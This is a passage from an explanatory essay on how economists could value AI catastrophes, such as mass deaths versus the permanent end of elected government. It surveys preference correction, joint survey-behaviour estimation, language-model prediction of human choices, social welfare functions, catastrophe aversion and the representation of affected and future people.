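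Researchers could underestimate mistakes if they only counted how many people changed their choice. When prices were nearly equal, the information changed about as many purchases as a price cut of 94 cents, less than half the average mistake of $2.11. In an extreme case, information could raise the bulb's value by $2 for half the buyers and lower it by $2 for the rest. Sales might not change, even though everyone had been wrong by $2. To measure mistakes, researchers need to question the same people before and after informing them.

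Researchers could do this for AI outcomes. Suppose a respondent judges outcome L, the permanent end of elected government, to be as bad as 40,000 deaths. She then learns that "permanent" means no later generation could restore elections, passes a quiz on this and raises her figure to 100,000. If the explanation was a pure nudge, she had underestimated how bad L is by the equivalent of 60,000 deaths. But the explanation may also have acted as a frame by making her think more about elections and less about the deaths. Researchers could test for this by adapting Allcott and Taubinsky's method and giving some respondents equally vivid information about the deaths.

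The method can't correct beliefs when nobody knows the right answer. Anyone can check that a bulb saves $40, but experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Even correct information may have little effect outside a survey. Allcott and Taubinsky gave shoppers information about bulbs in real shops and found no statistically significant effect on what the shoppers bought.

### Letting people settle their own inconsistencies

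Researchers can also ask people which of their choices were mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck did this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022) with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. Participants first saw six rules of rational choice, illustrated with coloured circles, and decided whether to let each rule choose for them. One rule was transitivity: if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose A over C. Participants who selected it agreed to let the experimenters use it to make a choice that would determine their pay.

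On average, about 85% of participants selected each rule. To check that they weren't agreeing with everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A in the example above. Only about 10% selected these opposites.

Participants then chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Those who had selected a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Whenever participants broke a rule they had selected, they saw the rule and their choices side by side. They could then change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

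| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the same choice every time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Removing an option you didn't choose changes nothing | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Replacing a part that both lotteries share changes nothing | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence: mixing both lotteries with the same third one changes nothing | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
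| Choose a lottery with better chances of every higher prize | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

Participants changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases and dropped the rule in 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck count the original choices that participants changed as mistakes by the participants' own standards. Fatigue may explain why participants left some conflicts unresolved.

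The evidence is much weaker for independence, which matters most for research on catastrophic risk because the standard gamble depends on it. When Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the test online with 500 people, those who broke the independence rule changed their choices to fit it in 31% of cases and dropped the rule in 24%. For an absurd rule that was the opposite of independence, the figures were 31% and 22%. People who scored below average on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it, while high scorers were about equally likely to do either. Many of those who changed their choices may have followed the rule only because it was on the screen.

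Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell University students to choose between imaginary retirement investments, without showing them any rules. They presented the same investments in several ways. For example, a student might see one 50% chance at age 35 followed by another at age 50, and later see the same prospect as a single 25% chance. If her choices differed, she saw both questions together and said whether it made sense to choose differently. The researchers also showed students pairs of questions they had answered consistently, to see whether being asked was enough to change their minds.

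The 237 students who returned for a second session a few weeks later revised 46.0% of their inconsistent pairs, compared with 1.9% of the consistent ones. From the start of the first session to the end of the second, inconsistent choices fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible, and circular rankings fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. Some students still let their choice depend on whether they had earlier turned down a safe investment. This kind of inconsistency didn't decline, and it may be a preference rather than a mistake.

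The students became more consistent, but not clearly more or less cautious. Benjamin (2022), an abstract with the same title, reports that people were less averse to risk after reconsidering. The revised working paper finds no systematic change, though its estimates are noisy.

People can become more consistent without finding out what they want. The students gave the same answer in both sessions 68.1% of the time before reconsidering and 72.2% of the time after. Even those who saw the same amounts of money both times ended up with the same answer only 77.7% of the time. When asked why they had revised a choice, students said 45.7% of the time that they had made a mistake at first. But 38.4% of the time they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues treat this as a sign that people came to understand their preferences better, but the experiment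 may have given them new ones.

Asking respondents to reconsider could still narrow the answers to questions about catastrophe. In the invented survey where 20% of respondents switched between L and outcome D (10,000 deaths with institutions intact), the share who preferred D was between 50% and 70%. If researchers show the switchers their conflicting answers, and switchers making up 8% of all respondents settle on D while another 2% settle on L, the range narrows to between 58% and 68%.

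### Estimating from surveys and behaviour together

People give up nothing by answering a survey, even when they are informed and can reconsider. Economists can address this by analysing survey answers together with real choices. In *Combining Revealed and Stated Preference Methods for Valuing Environmental Amenities* (1994), Wiktor Adamowicz, Jordan Louviere and Michael Williams did this for outdoor recreation in Alberta. Real trips showed where people would travel, but the features of real places tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which feature attracts visitors. The survey's choice experiment let the researchers vary the features separately and include some that no existing place had.

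In the logit model, noisier answers shrink all the coefficients together, so coefficients from a survey and from real choices can differ even if people's values are the same. Joint estimation allows for this with a scale parameter, μ. If β stands for the coefficients that explain real choices, the survey coefficients are μ × β. A μ of 0.5 means that every survey coefficient is half as large because the answers are noisier. A computer then searches for the β and μ that make all the recorded choices most probable, by maximising

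log L = Σ log P(real choice; β) + Σ log P(survey choice; μβ)

The first sum covers every real choice and the second covers every survey choice. To test whether people have the same values in both settings, researchers also estimate the two sets of coefficients separately and calculate

−2 × [log L(joint) − log L(real) − log L(survey)]

A large result means that forcing the coefficients to be proportional makes the model fit much worse. If the datasets share K attributes, researchers compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. Suppose the datasets share four attributes, and the log likelihoods are −500 for real choices, −800 for the survey and −1,303 for the joint model. The result is 6, below the usual threshold of 7.8 for three degrees of freedom, so the data are compatible with common values. Adamowicz, Louviere and Williams found that their separately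 estimated models looked different, but that preferences were similar once they allowed for scale.

To see what the behaviour adds, suppose households choose between electricity suppliers that differ in price and reliability. A survey adds a feature that no supplier offers, a guarantee that people can always override the AI system that runs the grid.

| Attribute | Real choices | Survey |
|---|---|---|
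| $1 on the yearly bill | −0.02 | −0.005 |
| One hour of power cuts a year | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Guaranteed human override | not available | +1.0 |

Avoiding an hour of power cuts is worth $5 in real choices (0.10 ÷ 0.02) but $10 in the survey (0.05 ÷ 0.005). With enough data, the test would reject common values across the two datasets, because respondents take the price less seriously when they don't have to pay it. If researchers assume this is the only distortion, they can use power cuts to link the datasets. The scale parameter is then 0.05 ÷ 0.10 = 0.5, and the override would have a coefficient of 1.0 ÷ 0.5 = 2.0 in real choices. Dividing by the price coefficient from real choices gives the override a value of 2.0 ÷ 0.02 = $100 a year, half the $200 estimated from the survey alone.

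The $100 figure depends on respondents not exaggerating how much they care about the override. No real choice includes that feature, so the researchers can't check this. The problem is worse for outcomes D and L, because money may be the only attribute that appears in both the survey and any real choice. Then K − 1 = 0 and the test can't be done, since some value of μ will reconcile any two price coefficients that have the same sign. Workers' choices involve a risk of death, but it is a small risk to themselves. If researchers treated it as the same attribute as 10,000 other people's deaths, they would be assuming how much people care about those deaths, which is what they wanted to find out.

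### Indices of well-being

Another way to use surveys is to ask people how their lives are going and combine the answers into an index. This requires weights, because health, freedom and happiness may not matter equally. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Nichole Szembrot estimated such weights from stated choices. They listed 136 aspects of well-being and had roughly 4,600 Americans choose between options that offered slightly more of some aspects and slightly less of others. Aspects related to family, health, security, values and freedom received high weights, as did happiness and life satisfaction.

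If a change in policy or technology alters people's ratings of these aspects, the change in their well-being is approximately

change in index = w₁ × (change in aspect 1) + w₂ × (change in aspect 2) + …

where each w is the weight people give an aspect. Suppose that freedom has a weight of 0.5 and security a weight of 1. If people's ratings of their freedom fall by 40 points under L and their ratings of their security rise by 5, the index falls by 0.5 × 40 − 1 × 5 = 15 points. People would lose 15 points' worth of well-being even if their incomes stayed the same, whereas in Jones's models they would lose nothing.

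The index is less useful for D, because people who have died can't give ratings. To compare the two outcomes, researchers would have to decide how many index points a year of life is worth. The weights also come from small changes, and losing the last of one's freedom may matter much more than losing the first bit.

### Asking a language model

Language models learn from an enormous amount of writing about what people want and regret. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested whether researchers can use a model to learn about human values. They wrote 28 short life stories and randomly varied details such as the person's income and age at death. Americans read pairs of stories and chose which life they would prefer for themselves. The sample, weighted to match the US population, contained 2,907 people and 29,748 choices. The team gave the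 same pairs to GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, and instructed it to answer as an American adult.

Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly chosen person about 66% of the time, or 68% when it reasoned before answering. So the model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

This is partly because people are inconsistent. When they saw the same pair again four weeks later, they chose the same life only 74% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people answered as if at random about 30% of the time. Without this noise, they estimate that an average of 80% of people would prefer the same life in a pair. They also estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86% of pairs without reasoning and 92% with it, although each figure has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

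The researchers then compared trade-off rates. The published coefficients imply the following differences between the model's values, in terms of income, and people's.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a longer life | 45% higher | 127% higher |
| Value of avoiding hardship at work | 31% lower | 75% higher |

Without reasoning, the differences are small enough to be due to chance. With reasoning, the model predicted people's choices slightly better, but its trade-off rates were further from theirs. So a model that predicts choices well may still give a poor estimate of how many deaths people consider as bad as the end of elections.

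The model can't have matched people's answers by reading the results, because the researchers collected its answers before publishing any of the human data. But when the model answered without reasoning, the order of the stories affected its choices about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. Telling the model about a respondent's age, sex, family and attitudes didn't meaningfully improve its predictions, so the model is a poor guide to how one person's values differ from another's. All the human respondents were American.

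For AI catastrophes, researchers could ask a model to choose between D and L thousands of times for very little money, but the largest obstacle is that they have no comparable survey of people to check its answers against. Even if the model correctly identified the majority view, its answers might not show that a large minority disagreed. AI companies also train their models in how to discuss AI risk, which could affect the answers. For now, a model would be more useful for testing a questionnaire before researchers pay for a survey, for instance by finding death tolls at which people are likely to disagree.

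### Whether people have preferences beneath their mistakes

Most attempts to correct mistakes assume that a person's mistakes hide a consistent set of preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) dispute this in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They argue that behavioural economists implicitly picture a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and assume that removing the shell's effects would reveal the agent's true preferences. But there may be no such agent, and psychology gives little reason to expect that preferences would be consistent without the mistakes.

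A diner might want whichever she sees first, cake or fruit, even though she knows exactly what both contain and how she will feel afterwards. She hasn't made a mistake that anyone could correct. Similarly, a respondent who has just read about victims may find 10,000 deaths unbearable, and after reading about later generations she may feel the same about the loss of elections. If she understood both outcomes perfectly each time, there may be no fact about which one she really considers worse.

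This criticism is weaker when applied to correcting false beliefs. Someone who thought a fluorescent bulb would save her no money has good reason to trust the choice she makes after learning otherwise more than her earlier one, even if her other preferences are inconsistent. The criticism is more damaging to the reconsideration experiments, where many people said the questions had changed what they wanted.

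In a comment on the article, the philosopher Daniel Hausman defended a more modest view of purified preferences. On this view, as Benjamin and colleagues describe it, a purified preference is an account of what matters most to a person, which she can accept or dispute. Economists can find such an account useful without believing that the preference was inside her all along. In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden replied that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they had criticised.

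*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers another defence, based on two meanings of rationality. Procedural rationality is about how a person reasons, while structural rationality is about whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural view, researchers can ask which consistent preferences fit a person best, without imagining a perfect reasoner inside her. But this may not settle every comparison, because the respondent's other preferences could fit equally well with D being worse and with L being worse.

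Sugden instead proposes a standard of opportunity, under which people are better off if they can get more of the things they might want and are willing to pay for, whatever they choose and however inconsistently. Economists can then recommend that a shop stock both cake and fruit without finding out which the diner truly prefers. They can also recommend letting households pay extra for a power supply that people can always override, as long as nobody else loses an option.

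Opportunities are harder to compare when each outcome takes away different ones. L takes away everyone's opportunity to choose a government, while D takes away every opportunity that 10,000 people had and leaves everyone else's political rights intact. Neither outcome leaves everyone with at least as many opportunities as the other, so nobody can rank them by counting opportunities without deciding how much the 10,000 people's losses matter compared with everyone else's.

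## Combining the values of different affected people

Even if researchers knew exactly how every person would fare in an outcome, they would still have to combine that information before a government could act on it. Economists do this with a social welfare function, a rule that turns the welfare of many people into one ranking of outcomes. Two rules can rank the same outcomes in opposite orders even when everyone agrees on the facts.

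### One country, several verdicts

Suppose a country has 50,000 people, of whom 10,000 are rich and earn $200,000 a year each, and 40,000 are poor and earn $2,000. An AI system will cause either outcome D, which here kills 10,000 of the poor and leaves institutions intact, or outcome L, which kills nobody but permanently ends elected government. The rich do slightly better under L than under D because the new rulers cut their taxes, while the poor do worse than the poor survivors of D because no politician needs their votes. Everyone knows in advance how they would fare. Welfare runs from 0 (dead) to 10, and all the numbers are invented.

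| Group | Welfare in D | Welfare in L | Most each person would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 rich people | 8 | 9 | $100,000 to get L |
| 10,000 poor people who die in D | 0 | 3 | $3,000 to get L (all their savings) |
| 30,000 other poor people | 5 | 3 | $2,000 to get D |

Cost-benefit analysis usually adds up people's willingness to pay. A utilitarian adds up their welfare instead. A third rule gives extra weight to the worse off by first converting each person's welfare into a number that rises more slowly as welfare rises, such as its square root, and then adding up those numbers. Raising one person's welfare from 0 to 1 then adds 1 to the total, while raising it from 8 to 9 adds only about 0.17.

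A quantile rule ranks the people in each outcome from worst off to best off, then compares the people at one chosen position, such as the middle (the median) or a tenth of the way up. It doesn't add people's values together.

| Rule | D | L | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of willingness to pay | $60 million | $1.03 billion | L |
| Utilitarian sum | 230,000 | 210,000 | D |
| Sum of square roots | 95,400 | 99,300 | L |
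| Median | 5 | 3 | D |
| A tenth of the way up | 0 | 3 | L |

Willingness to pay and the square-root rule both favour L. The square-root rule does so because 10,000 people would otherwise die, whereas willingness to pay does so because of how much the rich would pay, and it would still favour L if those 10,000 people had no money.

Quantile rules are rare in practice. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (Manski and Mullahy, 2026) proposes them for deciding which medical treatments to fund, where British authorities use averages. A lower position in the line reflects a stronger dislike of inequality. At the lowest position, only the worst-off person counts, as the philosopher John Rawls proposed.

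One advantage of a quantile rule is that it requires only a ranking of who is better off than whom, not a measure of by how much. In health surveys, some people rate certain conditions as worse than death, and researchers struggle to decide how far below zero to score them. An average depends on that score, but the median doesn't unless about half the respondents give such answers. The same problem would probably arise with L, since some people may consider life under a permanent dictatorship worse than death.

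The disadvantage is that the rule ignores everyone except the person at the chosen position. If D killed 24,000 of the poor instead of 10,000, the median person would still have a welfare of 5, and the median rule would still favour D.

### Why willingness to pay favours the rich

Each dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so she will pay more for the same improvement, as with the value of a statistical life. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) shows how to represent the effect of money in a choice experiment. If income affects only how much people mind paying, it changes all their willingness-to-pay figures by the same percentage and leaves the value they place on everything other than money unchanged. Income then has no effect on the rate at which they trade off deaths against elections, because that rate doesn't involve money.

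The value of a statistical life differs enormously between countries. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, give these averages:

| Countries | Value of a statistical life |
|---|---|
| Low income | $107,000 |
| Lower-middle income | $420,000 |
| Upper-middle income | $1.2 million |
| High income | $6.4 million |

At these values, 10,000 deaths in low-income countries are valued at $1.07 billion, about as much as 167 deaths in high-income countries. That is just above the $1 billion threshold for property damage in California's SB 53.

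Almost nobody has measured these values in poor countries. Viscusi and Masterman started from an American figure of $9.6 million and scaled it by income:

value in a country = $9.6 million × (income there ÷ American income)^e

The exponent e is the income elasticity, the percentage by which the value per life rises when income rises by 1%. They estimated it from 953 results in 68 studies of wages, but only 190 came from outside the United States. They found an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just over 1 elsewhere, so they used 1 for the table. For a country with a hundredth of American income, an elasticity of 1 gives $96,000 per life and an elasticity of 0.5 gives $960,000. Using surveys, Masterman and Viscusi estimate an elasticity of about 0.55 for rich countries and 1.0 for poor countries in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*.

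Governments that want to use willingness to pay without favouring the rich can apply distributional weights, which count a poor person's dollar for more. A common formula is

weight = (average income ÷ the person's income)^γ

where γ is again how quickly extra consumption loses value. In the invented country, the rich earn 100 times as much as the poor, so with γ = 1 each of their dollars counts for a hundredth of a poor person's. Measured in poor people's dollars, the $1 billion that the rich would pay for L shrinks to $10 million. Support for L then comes to $40 million against $60 million for D, and the verdict matches the utilitarian one.

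The weights can't fully correct for poverty when lives are at stake. If the people who die in D had saved only $500 each, they could offer only $5 million in total, though they would lose just as much by dying.

The verdict also depends on γ. If the value of a statistical life is proportional to income, all deaths count equally when γ = 1. With γ = 0, a death in a low-income country counts one-sixtieth as much as a death in a high-income country, and with γ = 2 it counts 60 times as much. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) derives a similar pattern for a single worldwide carbon price. With γ = 0, each region's preferred price counts in proportion to its wealth. With γ = 1, it counts roughly in proportion to population, and with γ above 1, poor regions' preferred prices count for more than their share of the population. An international limit on AI risk would raise the same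 issue, because countries would prefer different limits and could adopt only one.

Governments could avoid weights by using one value of life for everybody. That works well when rich countries pay for the protection. If a poor country had to pay for its own protection, using the American value of life could lead it to spend money on AI safety that its people would rather spend on clinics, including clinics that would save more lives.

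### Asking how much the worse off should count

Economists have often chosen γ and the form of the social welfare function themselves. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, wants them to learn from the public how much people care about equality, and argues that behaviour is a poor way to find out. Suppose that a person's utility is

u = f[v(c), P]

where v(c) is what she gets from her own choice c, and P describes everyone's circumstances, including how equal they are. Suppose also that u rises with v and that nothing she does alone changes P. Whatever she thinks of P, her best choice is then the one with the highest v. She will act as if she cared only about herself.

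A woman who would vote to give up a tenth of her income for a more equal country may therefore still claim every tax deduction she can. Her tax return looks the same as that of someone who doesn't care about equality. Similarly, we can't tell from a chatbot user's subscription how bad she thinks extinction would be. Manski acknowledges exceptions, such as small donations to large charities. But the argument applies to most choices economists observe, so he thinks it is "more promising" to ask people what they would choose in hypothetical situations, which needn't resemble existing ones.

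Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, put a question of this kind to a representative sample of 2,068 British adults. They told respondents to value raising someone's life satisfaction from 2 to 3, on a scale from 0 to 10, at 100. Respondents then said how much it was worth to raise someone by one point from each higher level. The median answer was 83 for the step from 3 to 4, 60 for 7 to 8 and 49 for 9 to 10.

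Layard and Oparina summarise the answers with a formula in which an extra point for someone at level U is worth U^−α. With α = 0 the formula is utilitarian, and as α grows it approaches a rule that counts only the worst-off person. They estimated α at 0.48, close to the 0.5 that produces the square-root rule.

In the invented country, the better outcome switches from D to L when α rises above about 0.37. Layard and Oparina's estimates of α ranged from 0.39 to 0.62, depending on how they treated the data, so L is better under all of them, though only narrowly under the lowest. But 21% of respondents said the questions made no sense to them at all. The estimate for that group was −0.10, which would make D better, compared with 0.61 for those who said the questions made complete sense.

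The way researchers ask matters even more. In Cooper and colleagues' gambles, raising someone from 8 to 10 was worth between about 2% and 13% as much as raising someone from 2 to 4, compared with more than 50% in Layard and Oparina's survey. The gambles imply an α of roughly 1.8 to 3.3. If death has a welfare of 0 and α is at least 1, the formula makes a death infinitely bad, so D would be worse than L even if it killed only one person. Neither estimate was meant for that use, and Layard and Oparina never asked about death. Researchers would have to ask people directly how a death compares with a large loss of welfare among the living.

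A short series of choices could reveal how a person would combine the harms to different groups. *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation* (Becquey, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of rules for doing this, set by a number p that ranges from 1 (utilitarian) to infinity (only the worst-hit group counts). Suppose one outcome does six points of harm to group A and none to group B, while another does four points of harm to each. If the groups are equally large, people prefer the first outcome if their p is below 1.7 and the second if it is higher. Each answer rules out part of the range of p, and the next question splits what is left.

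The method needed ten questions or fewer on average, but Becquey and colleagues tested it on language models, not people. The models gave roughly utilitarian answers when the search began at p = 1 and more egalitarian ones when it began at p = infinity. People's answers might also depend on the starting point, as they do when an interviewer suggests a number.

### Separate deaths and shared disasters

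All these rules compare outcomes that are certain. When outcomes are uncertain, people may also care whether deaths come one at a time or all at once. If each of 1,000 people has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, their risks could be independent, like those of drivers on different roads, or shared, so that either everyone dies or nobody does.

| | Independent risks | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies | 36.8% | 99.9% |
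| One person dies | 36.8% | 0% |
| Several people die, but not all | 26.4% | 0% |
| Everybody dies | practically 0% | 0.1% |
| Expected deaths | 1 | 1 |

Catastrophe aversion means preferring the independent risks to the shared one, even though each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same. One way to express it is to count d deaths as d^k units of harm. With k = 2, the expected harm is about 2 units for the independent risks and 1,000 for the shared one. With k = 0.5, each additional death adds less harm than the one before, and the shared risk is about a twenty-fourth as bad as the independent ones.

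Wanting people to share the same fate leads to the opposite preference. Independent risks often leave some people dead and others grieving for them, while a shared risk never does. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, knowing that one is defective but not which. Each person's risk is the same whether they split up or fly together, but if they fly together, no one in the family is left to mourn the others. Anyone who thinks this is a good reason to fly together has a reason to prefer the shared risk, and can't always act on it while also avoiding catastrophes.

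A related result concerns equal risks instead of equal fates. Ralph Keeney proved in 1980 that when risks are independent, spreading them more equally makes large death tolls more likely. Suppose one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe. If we make this fairer by giving each an independent 1-in-2 risk, the expected number of deaths is still one, but the chance that both die rises from zero to 1 in 4.

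*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reviews studies that asked people to make such choices for others. Of the 19 results it lists, 13 point towards accepting catastrophes, three towards avoiding them, and three are mixed. In one study, 222 people considered 25 to 30 deaths on the London Underground. 20% thought the deaths would be worse in a single accident, and 67% thought separate accidents would be worse.

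This is weaker evidence about AI than the count suggests. Most of the studies put fewer than 1,000 imaginary lives at risk, and some results may reflect fairness instead of an attitude to large accidents. Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin asked 53 people how to share a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% risk of death, while giving it all to the northerners would make their risk 5% and the southerners' 15%. All but one chose equal doses. The review counts this as accepting catastrophe because equal doses make the death toll slightly more variable, but the variance rises only from 8.75 to 9. The respondents had a much more obvious reason to reject the other plan, which gave the southerners no serum.

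Catastrophe aversion also varies with the kind of accident. A study of nuclear power found it, while one of road accidents found the opposite. Rheinberger and Treich suggest that people react more strongly to rare, dreaded dangers that they can't control, which would include many AI catastrophes. Wording can also reverse people's choices. In a problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, 72% chose the certain option when it was described as saving 200 people, but 78% chose the gamble when the same option was described as letting 400 die.

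Standard cost-benefit analysis is neutral between shared and independent risks, because it multiplies the expected number of deaths by a value per life. The utilitarian sum and the sum of square roots are neutral too, because they add up each person's contribution separately, so it makes no difference whose deaths coincide. A rule that isn't neutral has to be applied to the total rather than to each person separately, and it can go against everyone's preference. Suppose the shared risk fell to 0.9 in 1,000 while the independent risks stayed at 1 in 1,000. Each person would be safer with the shared risk and might prefer it, but the rule with k = 2 would still rank the independent risks as better.

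A 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people has the same expected deaths as an accident certain to kill 8 million, but only extinction prevents later generations from existing. Someone can think extinction is far worse for that reason without being averse to catastrophes as such. To separate the two attitudes, a survey would have to compare disasters that humanity survives.

### When a majority answers for the people most exposed

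A survey can represent a whole country but provide little information about the people who have the most at stake. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, studied this problem in the case of AI systems that decide who receives welfare benefits. These systems can be faster than public servants but may wrongly reject more claims.

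Their first experiment surveyed 987 Americans, 20% of them claimants. Participants considered 36 combinations in which AI was one to six weeks faster and made 5% to 30% more false rejections. They rated each from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). On average, they would accept 2.4 percentage points more false rejections for each week saved. Claimants' ratings of the AI were 5.9 points lower than other people's.

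If a government used the average rating of such a population, the result would be about 1.2 points from the view of non-claimants (20% of 5.9) and 4.7 points from the view of claimants. The difference is modest, but it favors non-claimants, who lose nothing when a claim is wrongly rejected, over claimants, who may then be unable to pay the rent. Unlike a utilitarian sum, an average of ratings counts every answer equally and so ignores how much more the claimants have at stake.

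Non-claimants could not fully correct for this by imagining themselves in a claimant's position. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to answer as a claimant or a non-claimant, so about half answered from the other group's point of view. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' ratings of the AI by 6.4 points, and claimants underestimated non-claimants' ratings by 4.8.

The second experiment surveyed 1,462 people in the UK, 48% of whom claimed Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. Claimants again rated the AI lower, by 5.7 points. This time participants earned a small bonus for each accurate guess about the other group. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' ratings by 4.2 points, while claimants' guesses were off by a statistically insignificant 0.9. Having claimed other benefits in the past, or knowing a claimant, did not noticeably improve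 non-claimants' guesses.

A third experiment, with 800 Americans, had less clear results. Participants chose between two AI systems, so they couldn't express a preference for a human. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, and gave errors slightly less weight. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about both, and claimants underestimated how much non-claimants cared about errors. Non-claimants misjudged what claimants wanted in all three experiments.

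Averaging survey answers could hide the views of the people a catastrophe would hurt most. If an AI-run attack on a power grid mainly endangers people who depend on medical equipment at home, a national average will mostly reflect the views of people who would just lose power for a few days. Researchers can recruit extra respondents from the endangered group and report their answers separately. A government would still have to decide how much more those answers should count.

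### People who cannot be asked

Children are among the people with the most to lose from a permanent change. Someone who is ten when elections end and lives to 80 spends 70 years under outcome L, while a 70-year-old who also lives to 80 spends ten. Surveys of adults leave children out. Teenagers could answer many of the questions themselves, but for younger children researchers must rely on parents or other adults. Parents know their children well and care about them, which may make them better judges than non-claimants were of claimants. But parents also have their own interests, such as keeping a job that AI might take or recovering from a disease it might cure.

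Researchers cannot survey people who are not yet born, so economists usually represent them by predicting their incomes and applying a discount rate, which makes a gain or loss count for less the later it comes. At 1% a year, a loss in 100 years counts for 37% of the same loss today, and at 5% it counts for less than 1%. Manski points out that researchers choose this rate themselves, although it expresses a value judgement about later generations. In 2007 the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus disagreed about climate policy partly because they chose different rates. Stern used a low rate and called for rapid cuts in emissions, while Nordhaus used a higher one and favoured moderate, slower action.

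In the invented country, counting a single later generation can change which outcome is better. If that generation has the same size and the same mix of rich and poor, and nobody in it dies because of D, then under the square-root rule L is better by about 3,900 for the present population, but D is better by about 18,400 for the next generation. D is therefore better overall if the next generation counts for at least 21% as much as the present one. Total willingness to pay is still higher for L, because the rich of the next generation would also outbid the poor.

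Researchers could ask living people how much weight later generations should get. Manski considers this feasible but says it is not the usual practice. The answers would reflect the values of people who benefit from spending less on the future. They would probably also depend on how the questions were worded, as people's answers about extinction do.

Choosing behind a veil of uncertainty, as in Cooper and colleagues' gambles, could remove that self-interest. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people would assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the outcome with the highest utilitarian sum. Rawls thought they would protect themselves against ending up in the worst position. If they also didn't know which generation they would belong to, Harsanyi's version would usually count strongly against L. Someone who could be born in any century would have little chance of being among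 the ten thousand who die in D, but under L she would almost certainly live after elections had ended. Rawls's version could still favour L, because the people who die young in D may be worse off than anybody living under L.

Governments can also appoint someone to speak for future people. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who advises public bodies and reviews their decisions. A commissioner can object when a plan ignores the long term, but knows no more than anyone else about what people in 2150 will want.

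Extinction raises a further difficulty because it determines whether future people exist. A utilitarian who adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live counts every life that extinction prevents as a loss. A utilitarian who compares average welfare does not, and could even prefer extinction to a long future in which people are slightly worse off than today. No survey of future people could settle this disagreement, because those people would not exist if extinction occurred.

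## Values that are unformed, or that AI itself would change

People who do not exist yet cannot say what they value, and many living people may have no view about an outcome such as the permanent end of elected government until an interviewer asks them. AI could also change the views people form, so that those who dread this outcome today come to like it once it has happened.

### Preferences that people form while answering

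In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of bets. In one pair, the first bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the second gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth just under $4 on average. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

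If people had been reporting an existing preference, both questions would have produced the same order. The usual explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little, while people who choose pay more attention to the chance of winning. Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference as they answer, from whatever the question brings to mind.

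This is less likely for familiar choices. Someone who prefers tea to coffee has drunk thousands of cups and noticed which she enjoyed more. Nobody has had that kind of experience with L. People who have lived under a dictatorship know part of what it would be like, but not what it means for one to be permanent.

L also sets goods against each other that people rarely have to trade. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. In the paper's account, she first judges each country by separate concepts, such as freedom and safety, then tries to weigh these judgements against each other, and finally chooses. The weighing can fail, leaving her with no preference between the countries even though she cares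 a great deal about both freedom and safety.

Failures of this kind may be common. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites a study of two decision experiments in which about half the participants made choices that did not fit standard models of rational preference.

So if a respondent says in a ten-minute survey that L is as bad as 60,000 deaths, her answer may reflect only what occurred to her in those ten minutes. If she has no settled figure, a better questionnaire would not uncover one. Researchers can still help her form a more considered one by giving her facts, opposing arguments and time.

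### Deliberation before answering

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random, representative sample of citizens, let them study and discuss the subject, and then survey them again. James Fishkin developed the method at Stanford University in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes a process in which participants receive vetted, balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups, and question experts who disagree with one another. The aim is to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly.

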